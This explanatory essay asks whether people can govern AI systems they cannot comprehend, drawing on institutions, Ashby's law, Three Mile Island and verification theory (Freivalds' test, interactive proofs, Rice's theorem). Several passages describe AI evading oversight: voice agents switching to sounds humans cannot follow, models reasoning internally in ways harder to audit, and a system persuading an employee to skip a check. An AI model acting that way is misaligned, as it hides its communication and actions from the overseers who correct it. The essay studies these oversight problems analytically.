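One sentence can fully describe a string of a million alternating zeros and ones. Most strings have no description that short, and we can prove this by counting. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n digits. Suppose people also write their descriptions in zeros and ones, and each description picks out at most one string. Fewer than 2<sup>n−9</sup> descriptions are at least ten digits shorter than the strings themselves. So fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by even ten digits, which is negligible out of a million. Mathematicians call strings that cannot be shortened incompressible. The same limit holds whatever language people use for the descriptions.

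A theorem that fits on one line may need a proof long enough to fill a library, and no general method can set a limit in advance on how long a theorem's shortest proof could be. If one could, a computer could determine whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for every statement of arithmetic.

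People can apparently get some answers only by running a calculation from beginning to end. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that required squaring a number about 80 trillion times, each time dividing by the same very large number and keeping the remainder. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Rivest expected the puzzle to take 35 years, but Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running a computer for about three and a half years. Rivest could get the answer quickly because he knew the prime factors of the large number. Nobody has found a shortcut that works without those factors, or proved that none exists. For some other problems, computer scientists have proved that every method needs at least a certain number of steps.

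Limits like these apply to any mind. No AI system, however intelligent, can give a short description of a string that has none. Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations since it began, so some calculations are too long for anything in it to have finished. But a faster mind with a larger memory reaches these limits much later than a person does. Suppose the right dose of a drug depended on ten thousand genetic variants, with no pattern among them. A computer could easily store the table of doses, but no doctor could learn it. The table would be all there was to know, so the doctor would not be missing any deeper idea.

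It isn't clear how much of what is worth knowing is like that table. Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny, unusually compressible part of all the mathematics that follows from the rules of logic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) likewise argues that nested definitions can shorten human mathematics exponentially but generally shorten formal mathematics as a whole far less. The evidence is stronger for human mathematics, which has been measured using Mathlib, than for the rest, where the claim depends on simplified models and complexity theory because no comparable library exists.

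### Would an AI system's concepts be different?

If people have kept to the compressible part of mathematics because it suits their minds, AI systems might not stay within it. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that when AI agents do the research, the scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Human taste then has less influence on which ideas a project develops.

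AI systems may well use fairly familiar concepts anyway, because short, reusable ideas reduce the work of a search for machines too, and because today's systems learn largely from what people have written. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which AI models that process both images and text formed concepts of objects that matched people's judgments of similarity. They also report that alignment, the training that fits a model to human wishes, makes its concepts less diverse. *Lean Census* (2026) compares AI-written Lean libraries with Mathlib, partly by measuring how much of a library's information Mathlib does not predict. The libraries it examines score between 90 and 95 percent, while Mathlib's own areas range from 89 to 95. This suggests that the AI-written code is about as unusual as a typical branch of human mathematics, although the measure could miss a new idea written in a familiar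 style.

However, AI systems do not have to think in words. Xie and Alanwar describe models that reason in images or internal numbers and beat models reasoning in sentences on several tasks. They recommend that systems use language to deal with people but not to reason internally, and they accept that this would make the systems harder to audit. They also recount a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began talking in English, confirmed that they were both AI, and switched to modem-like sounds. No human listener could follow the conversation, but a program could turn the sounds back into text. Reasoning that never existed as text would be much harder to translate.

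None of this work identifies a concept that an AI system uses and people cannot learn. Researchers have had some success teaching chess grandmasters ideas taken from the program AlphaZero. It would be hard to show that people could never learn a particular concept. They might fail only because it was taught badly, or because it was really a long table like the one for drug doses.

It is well established that human speed, memory and time are limited, though the exact numbers are uncertain, and that some truths have no short explanation. The claim that some ideas are permanently closed to people is a conjecture, as is Deutsch's claim that none are. An official who has to approve an AI system's plan by Friday doesn't need to know which claim is right, because if the plan depends on an idea that takes ten years to learn, she will have to decide without understanding it either way.

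## How have people governed institutions too large for one mind?

Officials were approving plans they did not fully understand long before AI existed. No finance minister can follow every payment her ministry makes, and no engineer knows the state of every line and transformer in a national grid. Yet most pensions arrive on time, the lights usually stay on, and teams like Hardwig's 99 physicists produce results that other physicists can use. This is probably the best argument for optimism about AI. If people can govern institutions that nobody fully understands, perhaps they can govern AI systems the same way. Whether that follows depends on how people govern those institutions.

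### Prices and other summaries

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind has all the knowledge an economy needs. Much of that knowledge is about particular circumstances rather than science. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will soon come up for sale. Such facts go out of date quickly. They also get lost in statistics, which lump together items whose differences in location or quality may matter to a particular decision. A central planning board would therefore lack these facts however clever its members were.

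The shipper has the opposite problem, since he knows his own ships but not what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's solution was prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers use less. Some switch to substitutes, which become more expensive in turn, so the people who use those economize too. Perhaps only a handful of all these people know what happened to the tin. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

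Power grids have a similar device in their frequency. All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, so the frequency is nearly the same everywhere, about 50 cycles a second in Europe. When people switch on their kettles and draw more power than the stations are supplying, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency drops. A station can respond by raising its output without its operators needing to know whose kettles caused the drop.

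Hayek was answering the economist Oskar Lange, who defended a form of market socialism. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who later replied to Hayek, think modern computers make central planning feasible. Faster computers help with the arithmetic, but planners would still have to find out about the half-empty steamer. That is easier now that shipping companies track cargo electronically, so this part of Hayek's case is weaker than it was in 1945.

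Markets are a doubtful example of governing because nobody sets their aims. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers care about, so a factory that poisons a river can sell its goods cheaply until a legislature or a court intervenes. Summaries such as credit ratings can also mislead many people at once. Before 2008, investors bought securities made from thousands of mortgages because rating agencies had given them top grades. Few buyers looked at the mortgages, and many of the grades were badly wrong.

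### Rooms and cubicles

The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon argued that people have too little time, knowledge and attention to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. Organizations cope with these limits by giving each member a problem small enough to handle.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the advantage of building from subassemblies with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls apart. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption loses him only a few parts' work. If there is a one percent chance of an interruption each time they add a part, Tempus completes a watch in 44 of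 every million attempts. Simon calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, but he counted only the work Hora loses. Including the work Hora completes lowers the ratio to about 2,000.

Dividing a system into parts can also make it easier to understand. Simon imagined a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, but the building takes days. After the first few hours, an observer needs only one thermometer per room. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. Similarly, a minister can monitor her pensions office by its costs and backlog without knowing what each clerk did.

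Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have this property, although he thought it was common in nature. He also suggested that if there are important complex systems without this structure, people may largely fail to notice or understand them, which could explain why the property seems so common.

### Auditors, courts and rivals

Auditors find out whether a government office's figures are true by checking a sample. If one percent of a ministry's invoices are false, an auditor who picks 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one false invoice. She doesn't need to know how to build a bridge to discover that the ministry paid for one twice. But sampling is a poor way to find rare errors, and she would almost certainly miss a single false invoice among a million.

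Liability helps where auditors cannot look. A builder who must pay if a roof collapses has a reason to check the beams that no inspector will see. A court needs to understand the roof only if it collapses, and it can then call engineers to explain.

Both devices work better if outsiders can challenge insiders. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to the company. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, read the same published accounts. He couldn't work out what Enron's dealings with its executives' partnerships meant, but he could see that the company was earning about 7 percent on its capital, probably less than its cost of capital. He bet against Enron a year before it collapsed. Chanos understood less about Enron than its auditors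 did, but he had more to gain from finding problems.

### Twenty disturbances and four responses

Ashby, the cyberneticist whose ideas Lem drew on, found a limit that applies to all these arrangements. He set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety. By variety he meant the number of distinct possibilities, usually measured as a logarithm. If V<sub>D</sub> is the variety of the disturbances, V<sub>R</sub> that of the regulator's responses and V<sub>O</sub> that of the outcomes, then

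V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>.

Suppose that overnight rain raises a reservoir by anything from 1 to 20 centimetres, in whole centimetres, with each amount equally likely. The keeper wants to bring the water back to the same level every morning. Her gate has four settings, which lower the water by 0, 5, 10 or 15 centimetres. This is the best she can do:

| Overnight rise | Gate lowers the water by | Final height above the old level |
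|---|---|---|
| 1–5 cm | 0 cm | 1–5 cm |
| 6–10 cm | 5 cm | 1–5 cm |
| 11–15 cm | 10 cm | 1–5 cm |
| 16–20 cm | 15 cm | 1–5 cm |

She is left with five possible levels, and no other way of using the gate's four settings would leave fewer. At any one setting, different rises lead to different levels, so each final level can result from at most four rises, one per setting. Twenty rises must therefore produce at least 20 ÷ 4 = 5 levels. In bits, the disturbance has a variety of log<sub>2</sub> 20, or about 4.3, and her responses have a variety of log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2. That leaves log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits, uncontrolled.

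This form of the bound holds only if, for any fixed response by the regulator, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes. Sometimes the surroundings absorb part of the variety, which *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls buffering and accounts for by subtracting a further term, K. For example, a marsh might soak up some of the water, so that rises of 1 and 2 centimetres end at the same level, as do rises of 3 and 4, and so on. K is then one bit, and the keeper might reduce the number of levels to three. If some rises are more likely than others, a similar inequality holds for entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which takes the probabilities into account.

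The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, but it doesn't show whether any of them is harmful. If every level up to 5 centimetres is safe, the keeper has all the control she needs. She may end up with more outcomes than the minimum, for instance if she misreads the gauge. But no invention can get below it, because Ashby derived it by counting the possible combinations, not from an experiment. He also expressed the law as a limit on communication, in that a regulator cannot remove more variety than the information it can carry. If Zheng and Meister's estimate is right, a person working alone can supply only about ten bits a second, however intelligent.

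A regulator with too few responses can add more. The keeper could install a gate with twenty settings, and a ministry can hire inspectors, though each extra bit of variety requires twice as many distinct responses. The alternative is to reduce the variety the regulator faces. Ashby thought the difficulty of governing a large system depends on the variety of its disturbances rather than its size, and that this variety may be smaller than it looks. If the reservoir only ever rose by 5, 10, 15 or 20 centimetres, the keeper's four settings would be enough to leave it at exactly the same level every morning. Ashby called such a regularity a constraint, and thought finding one was the only hope for a regulator that could neither add responses nor lower its standards.

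Institutions often create constraints when they cannot find existing ones. A tax office makes everyone fill in the same form, and a city requires standard wiring so that its inspectors don't have to work out each electrician's own system. Simon's departments have a similar effect, since most of what happens inside them never reaches the minister. These simplifications lose detail, as Hayek complained that statistics do. For example, a widow may need her pension even though her circumstances fit none of the boxes on the form.

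### Does a regulator have to understand the system?

Ashby later seemed to prove something much less helpful to the optimists. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that regulating a system requires building a model of it, but no minister has anything like a complete model of her ministry in her head.

They proved the narrower claim that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's state, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome, and a regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action in a given state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Its designer could make the outcomes more predictable by choosing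 the action with the likelier outcome more often, so the regulator is not optimal. Any actions that an optimal regulator mixes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the designer can discard all but one of them.

By this standard, the keeper's list of gate settings is a model of the rainfall, although it contains nothing about clouds. Conant and Ashby also conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and called those unnecessarily complex. In the discussion of *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a reader quotes the researcher John Wentworth as saying that the paper's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing how a system works. The same discussion includes the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which counts as a good regulator because the temperature is perfectly predictable.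 A commenter on Wentworth's post, *fixing the good regulator theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby introduce regulation as securing good outcomes and then switch to entropy.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replaced the theorem with one about staying within acceptable limits. They call an agent a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment stay within those limits indefinitely. They proved that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information comes in. But the observer partly chooses these beliefs, and they may be trivial.

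So neither theorem shows that a government must understand, in the ordinary sense, what it governs. But understanding can still help. If someone builds a dam upstream, the keeper's list will stop working, and a keeper who knows why each setting was right is more likely to notice that it no longer is.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had the right response to an accident available but rejected it. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident for the President's Commission that investigated it. He explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that it began with minor faults, probably including a valve that let water into the equipment for purifying the plant's feedwater. Then a relief valve that had opened to release pressure failed to close, and water that should have been cooling the reactor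 escaped. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut.

Emergency pumps came on automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators then saw two readings that seemed to contradict each other: pressure was falling in the reactor, but the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. They feared that the tank would fill, which could damage the plant, and they had no instrument that measured the water level in the core. So they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the core uncovered for long periods and severely damaged it. The Commission found that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open.

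The operators had plenty of information. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. They dismissed a sudden jump in pressure as an instrument fault, which was reasonable because several instruments were faulty.

Other people had known about the danger for more than a year. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the pumps. The reactor was running at only about 9 percent of capacity, and they found the valve before it did any harm. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The memo moved slowly through the company until a colleague asked about it at a water cooler and heard something like "it's okay, no problem". The company sent the warning only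 after the accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a separate report describing almost the same sequence of events. It also received about 2,000 reports a year from power companies about events that might affect safety, and had no reasonable system for analysing them.

Perrow blamed the design of the whole system. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the conclusion in his later book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties he thought were dangerous. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in unexpected ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or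 three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in some other designs. Between them, the engineers and operators probably understood every part of the plant, but they could not combine what they knew in time.

Perrow called this a normal accident, meaning one that is bound to happen eventually in such a system. He didn't think more warnings would help, because linking every plant and laboratory together would give them all more signals than they could handle. The lesson of the accident was also hard to apply. New instructions favoured keeping the pumps running, but they proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the authorities largely reversed them.

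Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only safety measure he considered was adding backup devices, which makes a system more complex. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its connections. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Some precautions, such as a ship's lifeboats, can help even when no one foresaw the cause of the accident. Perrow had also predicted about sixteen further serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. The category he used is too loose to test his prediction properly, but no American power reactor had another meltdown in the next four decades, which suggests that the industry learned more than he expected.

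### Can the same devices govern AI systems?

Most of these devices can be used on AI systems, but they relied on people who understood their own part of the work, had something to lose, could refuse an order or report it, and worked at about the same speed as their checkers. AI systems lack some of these traits entirely, so the analogy supports modest optimism that people can govern what they don't comprehend if they can build substitutes for what is missing.

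A neural network has no equivalent of the clerk whom an auditor can question about an odd figure. Researchers can identify some of a large network's internal structure, but nobody can yet divide it into isolated parts and monitor each with a simple measurement. People can instead set limits around each AI system by giving it a narrow task, specifying what it must deliver, and testing that before anything else uses it. Programmers have long divided software this way. A company can test a program's modules separately even if its staff have no complete mental model of the program, though parts can interact in ways that no separate test reveals, as they did in the accident at Three Mile Island.

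An AI system has no salary or licence to lose, and a court cannot usefully fine it. Holding the company that built or used the system liable, as courts do with other machines, is a good substitute. Perrow proposed that every propane truck in a city should carry enough insurance to cover blowing up a few buildings. He also criticized an American law that capped nuclear companies' liability and passed the rest of the cost to taxpayers. A similar cap for AI companies would weaken their reasons to be careful. But liability only encourages a company to look for errors and doesn't give it a way to find them, whereas a clerk who fears for her job can usually tell whether an invoice is false.

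Officials can also refuse. In 1983, when a Soviet computer system showed five American missiles approaching, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. Developers can train an AI system to decline harmful requests, but whoever controls the training controls what it declines. A ruler who relies on thousands of officials has to keep most of them willing, while one who relies on thousands of copies of a model needs only its owner's cooperation. Replacing officials with AI is therefore one way people could gradually lose influence over their institutions. It would help to keep human officials at the steps where a refusal matters most and to keep records that outsiders can inspect, but neither fully replaces having thousands of officials who might refuse.

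Copies also weaken the checks that rival institutions provide. If ten reviewers each have an independent 20 percent chance of missing an error, the chance that they all miss it is about one in ten million. Ten identical copies of one reviewer may all miss it 20 percent of the time. AI systems can check one another's work, but a second system adds much less protection if it learned from the same data as the first. Separate companies, different training methods and human checkers would all make the errors less alike, though they would add expense.

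Speed may be the hardest difference to deal with. Auditing and company law developed over centuries, often in response to disasters, but AI developers replace their systems within months, so a good record may belong to a version that nobody uses any more. An AI system can also do more in a day than its supervisors can read in a year. Automatic limits are a partial substitute for human supervision. On 6 May 2010, when American share prices were collapsing within minutes, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied and then recovered, although some individual shares went on trading at absurd prices for several more minutes. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation of the crash.

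The exchange had decided in advance what should trigger a pause, and a trader can safely wait five seconds. In some systems, stopping is dangerous, and a supervisor who doesn't understand what is happening may stop the wrong thing. The operators at Three Mile Island were free to cut back the cooling pumps, and they did so when the reactor needed more water.

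## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

The operators at Three Mile Island could not test their guess about the reactor, because no instrument measured the water level in the core. People who supervise an AI system similarly need a way to test its answers without being as capable as the system. For some problems, a weak checker can confirm an answer that it could never have found. Most hopes of governing systems cleverer than people depend on this kind of checking in some form.

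In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, a number with 21 digits, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in less than an hour, without trusting Cole or knowing how he found them.

### Puzzles with quick checks

NP is the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the set of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of Sudoku, since a puzzle that is painstaking to solve takes only seconds to check. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives a larger example,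 in which a Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But to check a proposed list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

The quick check works only if the answer is yes. If no such group exists, there is no list to check, and nobody knows of a kind of short proof that would always work. Other problems have short proofs for both answers. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables, with no enemies at the same table. A seating plan proves that it can be done. If it can't be done, an odd number of the guests can always be arranged in a ring so that each is an enemy of the next. When the host alternates tables around the ring, the last guest has an enemy at both tables. Both the plan and the ring are certificates, like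 the ones that Lean checks.

Claims that a system is safe tend to be harder to check than claims that it is unsafe. One input that makes a program leak a password proves that the program is unsafe, but to prove that no such input exists, an engineer has to account for every possible input.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence at 96 percent, up one point because Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the conjecture. The next day he wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime. He argues in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the new result provides no technique for handling the full power of computation.

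Whether P equals NP matters less for governing AI than one might expect. If they are equal, quick checks stay quick, and the checker might be able to find the answers herself. The main harm would be to cryptography, including the digital signatures that show who produced a file. Fortnow notes that even then, the algorithm for finding answers might be too slow to use. If P and NP differ, some problems are harder to solve than to check, but that doesn't make any particular answer easy to check. In either case, a doctor has no quick way to test whether a treatment plan is the best possible.

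### A trillion multiplications

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. To find each entry in the product of two matrices, A and B, the computer takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies the matching numbers, and adds up the results. If each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the product has 100 million entries, and each entry takes 10,000 multiplications, for a total of one trillion.

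In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the result that takes much less computation. Suppose someone claims that the product of A and B is C. The checker makes a random list r of 10,000 zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the resulting list, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is right, the two always match. Each of the three matrix-by-list products takes 100 million multiplications, so the check takes about 300 million.

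A small example shows how the test catches errors. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 instead of 50.

| Random list r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
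| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

If C contains an error, at least half the possible lists will reveal it, whatever the size of the matrix. For any wrong entry in C, we can pair up the lists that differ only in the digit that multiplies it. Switching that digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides by the size of the error, so the two sides can't match for both lists. Twenty checks with fresh lists leave a chance of at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or less than one in a million, of accepting a wrong product. They take about six billion multiplications, or 0.6 percent of the original work.

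The checker must choose r after she receives C, because a cheat who knew r in advance could put the errors where r has zeros. Fixed checks also miss certain errors. One older method compares sums of rows and columns, but *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many patterns of errors leave those sums unchanged. According to *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm*, as of 2018 nobody had found a comparably fast check that doesn't use randomness.

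*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a version that needs only one random number, r, and uses its powers r, r<sup>2</sup>, r<sup>3</sup> and so on as the list. The check misses an error only if r solves a particular polynomial equation, which has at most 10,000 solutions. If the checker picks r at random from a trillion possibilities, the chance that a single check misses an error is at most one in a hundred million.

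For matrix multiplication, people know that checking an answer is easier than finding it, whatever method anyone invents. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows as n<sup>9/4</sup>, while the work of checking the product with Freivalds' test grows only as n<sup>2</sup>. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that every method needs at least n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with 300 million for one check. No practical method comes close to that minimum, so the real saving is far larger.

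People who rent an AI model on someone else's computers could use the test to check whether the owner really ran it. But the test doesn't always save work. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a way to verify such calculations, notes that checking the product of a matrix and a single list of numbers takes about as much work as recomputing it. The test also confirms only the arithmetic, so a network could pass it and still give a patient the wrong diagnosis.

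### Questions for an untrusted prover

A checker can sometimes test a claim about something she cannot perceive. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If he can see a difference, he will be right every time, but if he is guessing, his chance of being right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. If he passes twenty rounds, she can be confident that the balls differ, though not that they differ in colour, since he may have been looking at a scratch.

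Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie, while the checker has only a modest computer and random numbers. Around 1990 Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for counting problems. For example, the prover might claim to know how many settings of 300 switches meet a list of conditions. There are 2<sup>300</sup> settings, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, so the checker could never go through them all. The prover may also claim that no setting works, and the checker would usually have no short certificate for that.

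The proof works like this:

1. They turn the conditions into a polynomial that equals 1 for every setting that meets them and 0 for every other setting, with 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off. For the condition "x or y", x + y − xy will do.
2. The prover states the total over all settings. He also sends a polynomial in x alone, which gives the subtotal for each value of x. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total.
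3. She picks a random number, which needn't be 0 or 1, and substitutes it for x. The prover must now justify the subtotal for that number in the same way, using the next switch.
4. After the last switch, every variable has a number. The checker puts these numbers into the original polynomial and sees whether the result matches the prover's last claim.

For "x or y", three of the four settings of x and y make it true. An honest prover would send x + 1, which is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, for a total of 3. Suppose a liar claims that all four settings work. He needs values that add up to 4, so he sends 2x + 1. The checker picks x = 7, which commits him to a subtotal of 15, although the true subtotal is 8. He now needs a polynomial in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, so he sends y + 7. She picks y = 5, which commits him to 12. She then calculates x + y − xy herself, gets 7 + 5 − 35 = −23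 instead of 12, and knows that he lied.

The liar escapes detection only if one of her random numbers is a point where his false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of low degree agree in only a few places, so he has almost no chance if she picks from a large enough range. With 300 switches, she needs 300 rounds instead of 10<sup>90</sup> additions.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class, PSPACE, includes working out who would win many kinds of board game if both sides played perfectly. Interactive proofs can't go beyond it, so the theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. A checker can therefore test claims far beyond her own computing power, even if she doesn't trust the prover. But an honest prover still has to solve the problem, which may mean adding up 10<sup>90</sup>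 cases or finding a shortcut, and no AI system can do that for every problem in the class.

Sometimes the checker doesn't need to read the whole proof. A reader who samples lines of an ordinary proof will probably miss a single mistake. In the early 1990s, computer scientists showed how to rewrite any formal proof as a "probabilistically checkable proof", in which any mistake spreads throughout the text. If the statement is false, a checker who reads a few randomly chosen symbols will find a contradiction at least half the time, however long the proof is. Twenty such checks bring the risk of accepting a false statement below one in a million. The prover must fix the whole text before the checker chooses where to look.

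### Is it possible to check the whole system?

All of these methods test one answer or claim at a time. Checking a whole system is much harder, because it means checking everything the system might ever do. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing a password. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

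*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It considers a perfect harm detector, which can tell whether any given program will harm people. For any program T, someone could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T stops, so the detector would reveal whether T stops. Turing showed that no program can always do that. The perfect detector therefore cannot exist, and neither can a system that blocks exactly the harmful programs.

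*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whether an AI system has the aims people want. It also uses Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof to argue that any formal framework rich enough to reason about such a system will leave some true statements about its safety unprovable. But the statement a regulator cares about may not be one of them.

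The standard reply is that these theorems concern all possible programs, while engineers only have to verify the ones they build. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what it will do. Programmers have also verified much more useful software. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

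A checker can also refuse any program she can't verify. She will reject some safe programs, but Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. Designers can help by starting from parts they have already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. This reply seems right that the theorems don't rule out safe AI, since they apply equally to ordinary software such as word processors, which can be safe.

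Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. This fairly describes today's AI systems, which developers train rather than assemble from verified parts. But people can restrict what they accept from a system without restricting the system itself. A company could let an AI system write any code it likes and run only the programs that come with a proof. The company would still have to stop the system from acting in other ways, such as persuading an employee to skip the check.

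Verification also has practical limits. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it might be in, but a program with only 300 bits of memory has about 10<sup>90</sup> states. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that general verification problems quickly become too hard to compute, and *The Alignment Trap* (2025) also presents this difficulty as a barrier to verifying alignment. These results probably matter more to engineers than Rice's theorem, but like the theorem, they don't rule out systems designed to be easy to check.

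A further difficulty is that harm depends on more than the program. The command "open the valve" could flood a valley if the computer controls a dam, but does nothing if the computer is connected to a printer. Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues, against Alfonseca and colleagues, that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has traits such as harmfulness.

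### Answers with no exact test

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that people could write perfectly reliable safety rules in a precise programming language. The more hopeful results need something just as exact. Freivalds' test requires two particular matrices, and an interactive proof starts from a polynomial. The Australian team compared seL4 with a written specification, but could not prove that the specification covered everything users would want.

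Exactness is hard even in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that if someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, Lean may verify a different theorem from the one they meant. But mathematicians can compare the Lean statement with the original and correct it.

Nobody has defined exactly what makes a summary fair. An editor could require every sentence to match one in the original report and each side to get the same number of words. A summary of a drug trial could pass both tests and still omit that four patients died. The editor could add a rule about deaths, but the next summary might leave out who paid for the trial. An AI system trained to satisfy the rules may find such gaps more often than a person would. Developers also train systems on people's ratings or on written principles, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable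 nor Sufficient* argues that this moves the problem to the specification. For example, the ratings may reward a summary for sounding fair.

A minister has the same difficulty if an AI system recommends an economic policy. Her staff can check that the budget adds up and that the laws it cites exist. They can't look up how people will respond over the next ten years, or how many lost jobs cheaper food would justify. Two ministers could agree on every forecast and still disagree about the policy. She can break the question into smaller ones and check those that have exact answers. For the rest she has to rely on evidence and argument, which can't guarantee that the chance of error is below one in a million.

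## Can a proof be trusted if nobody can read it?

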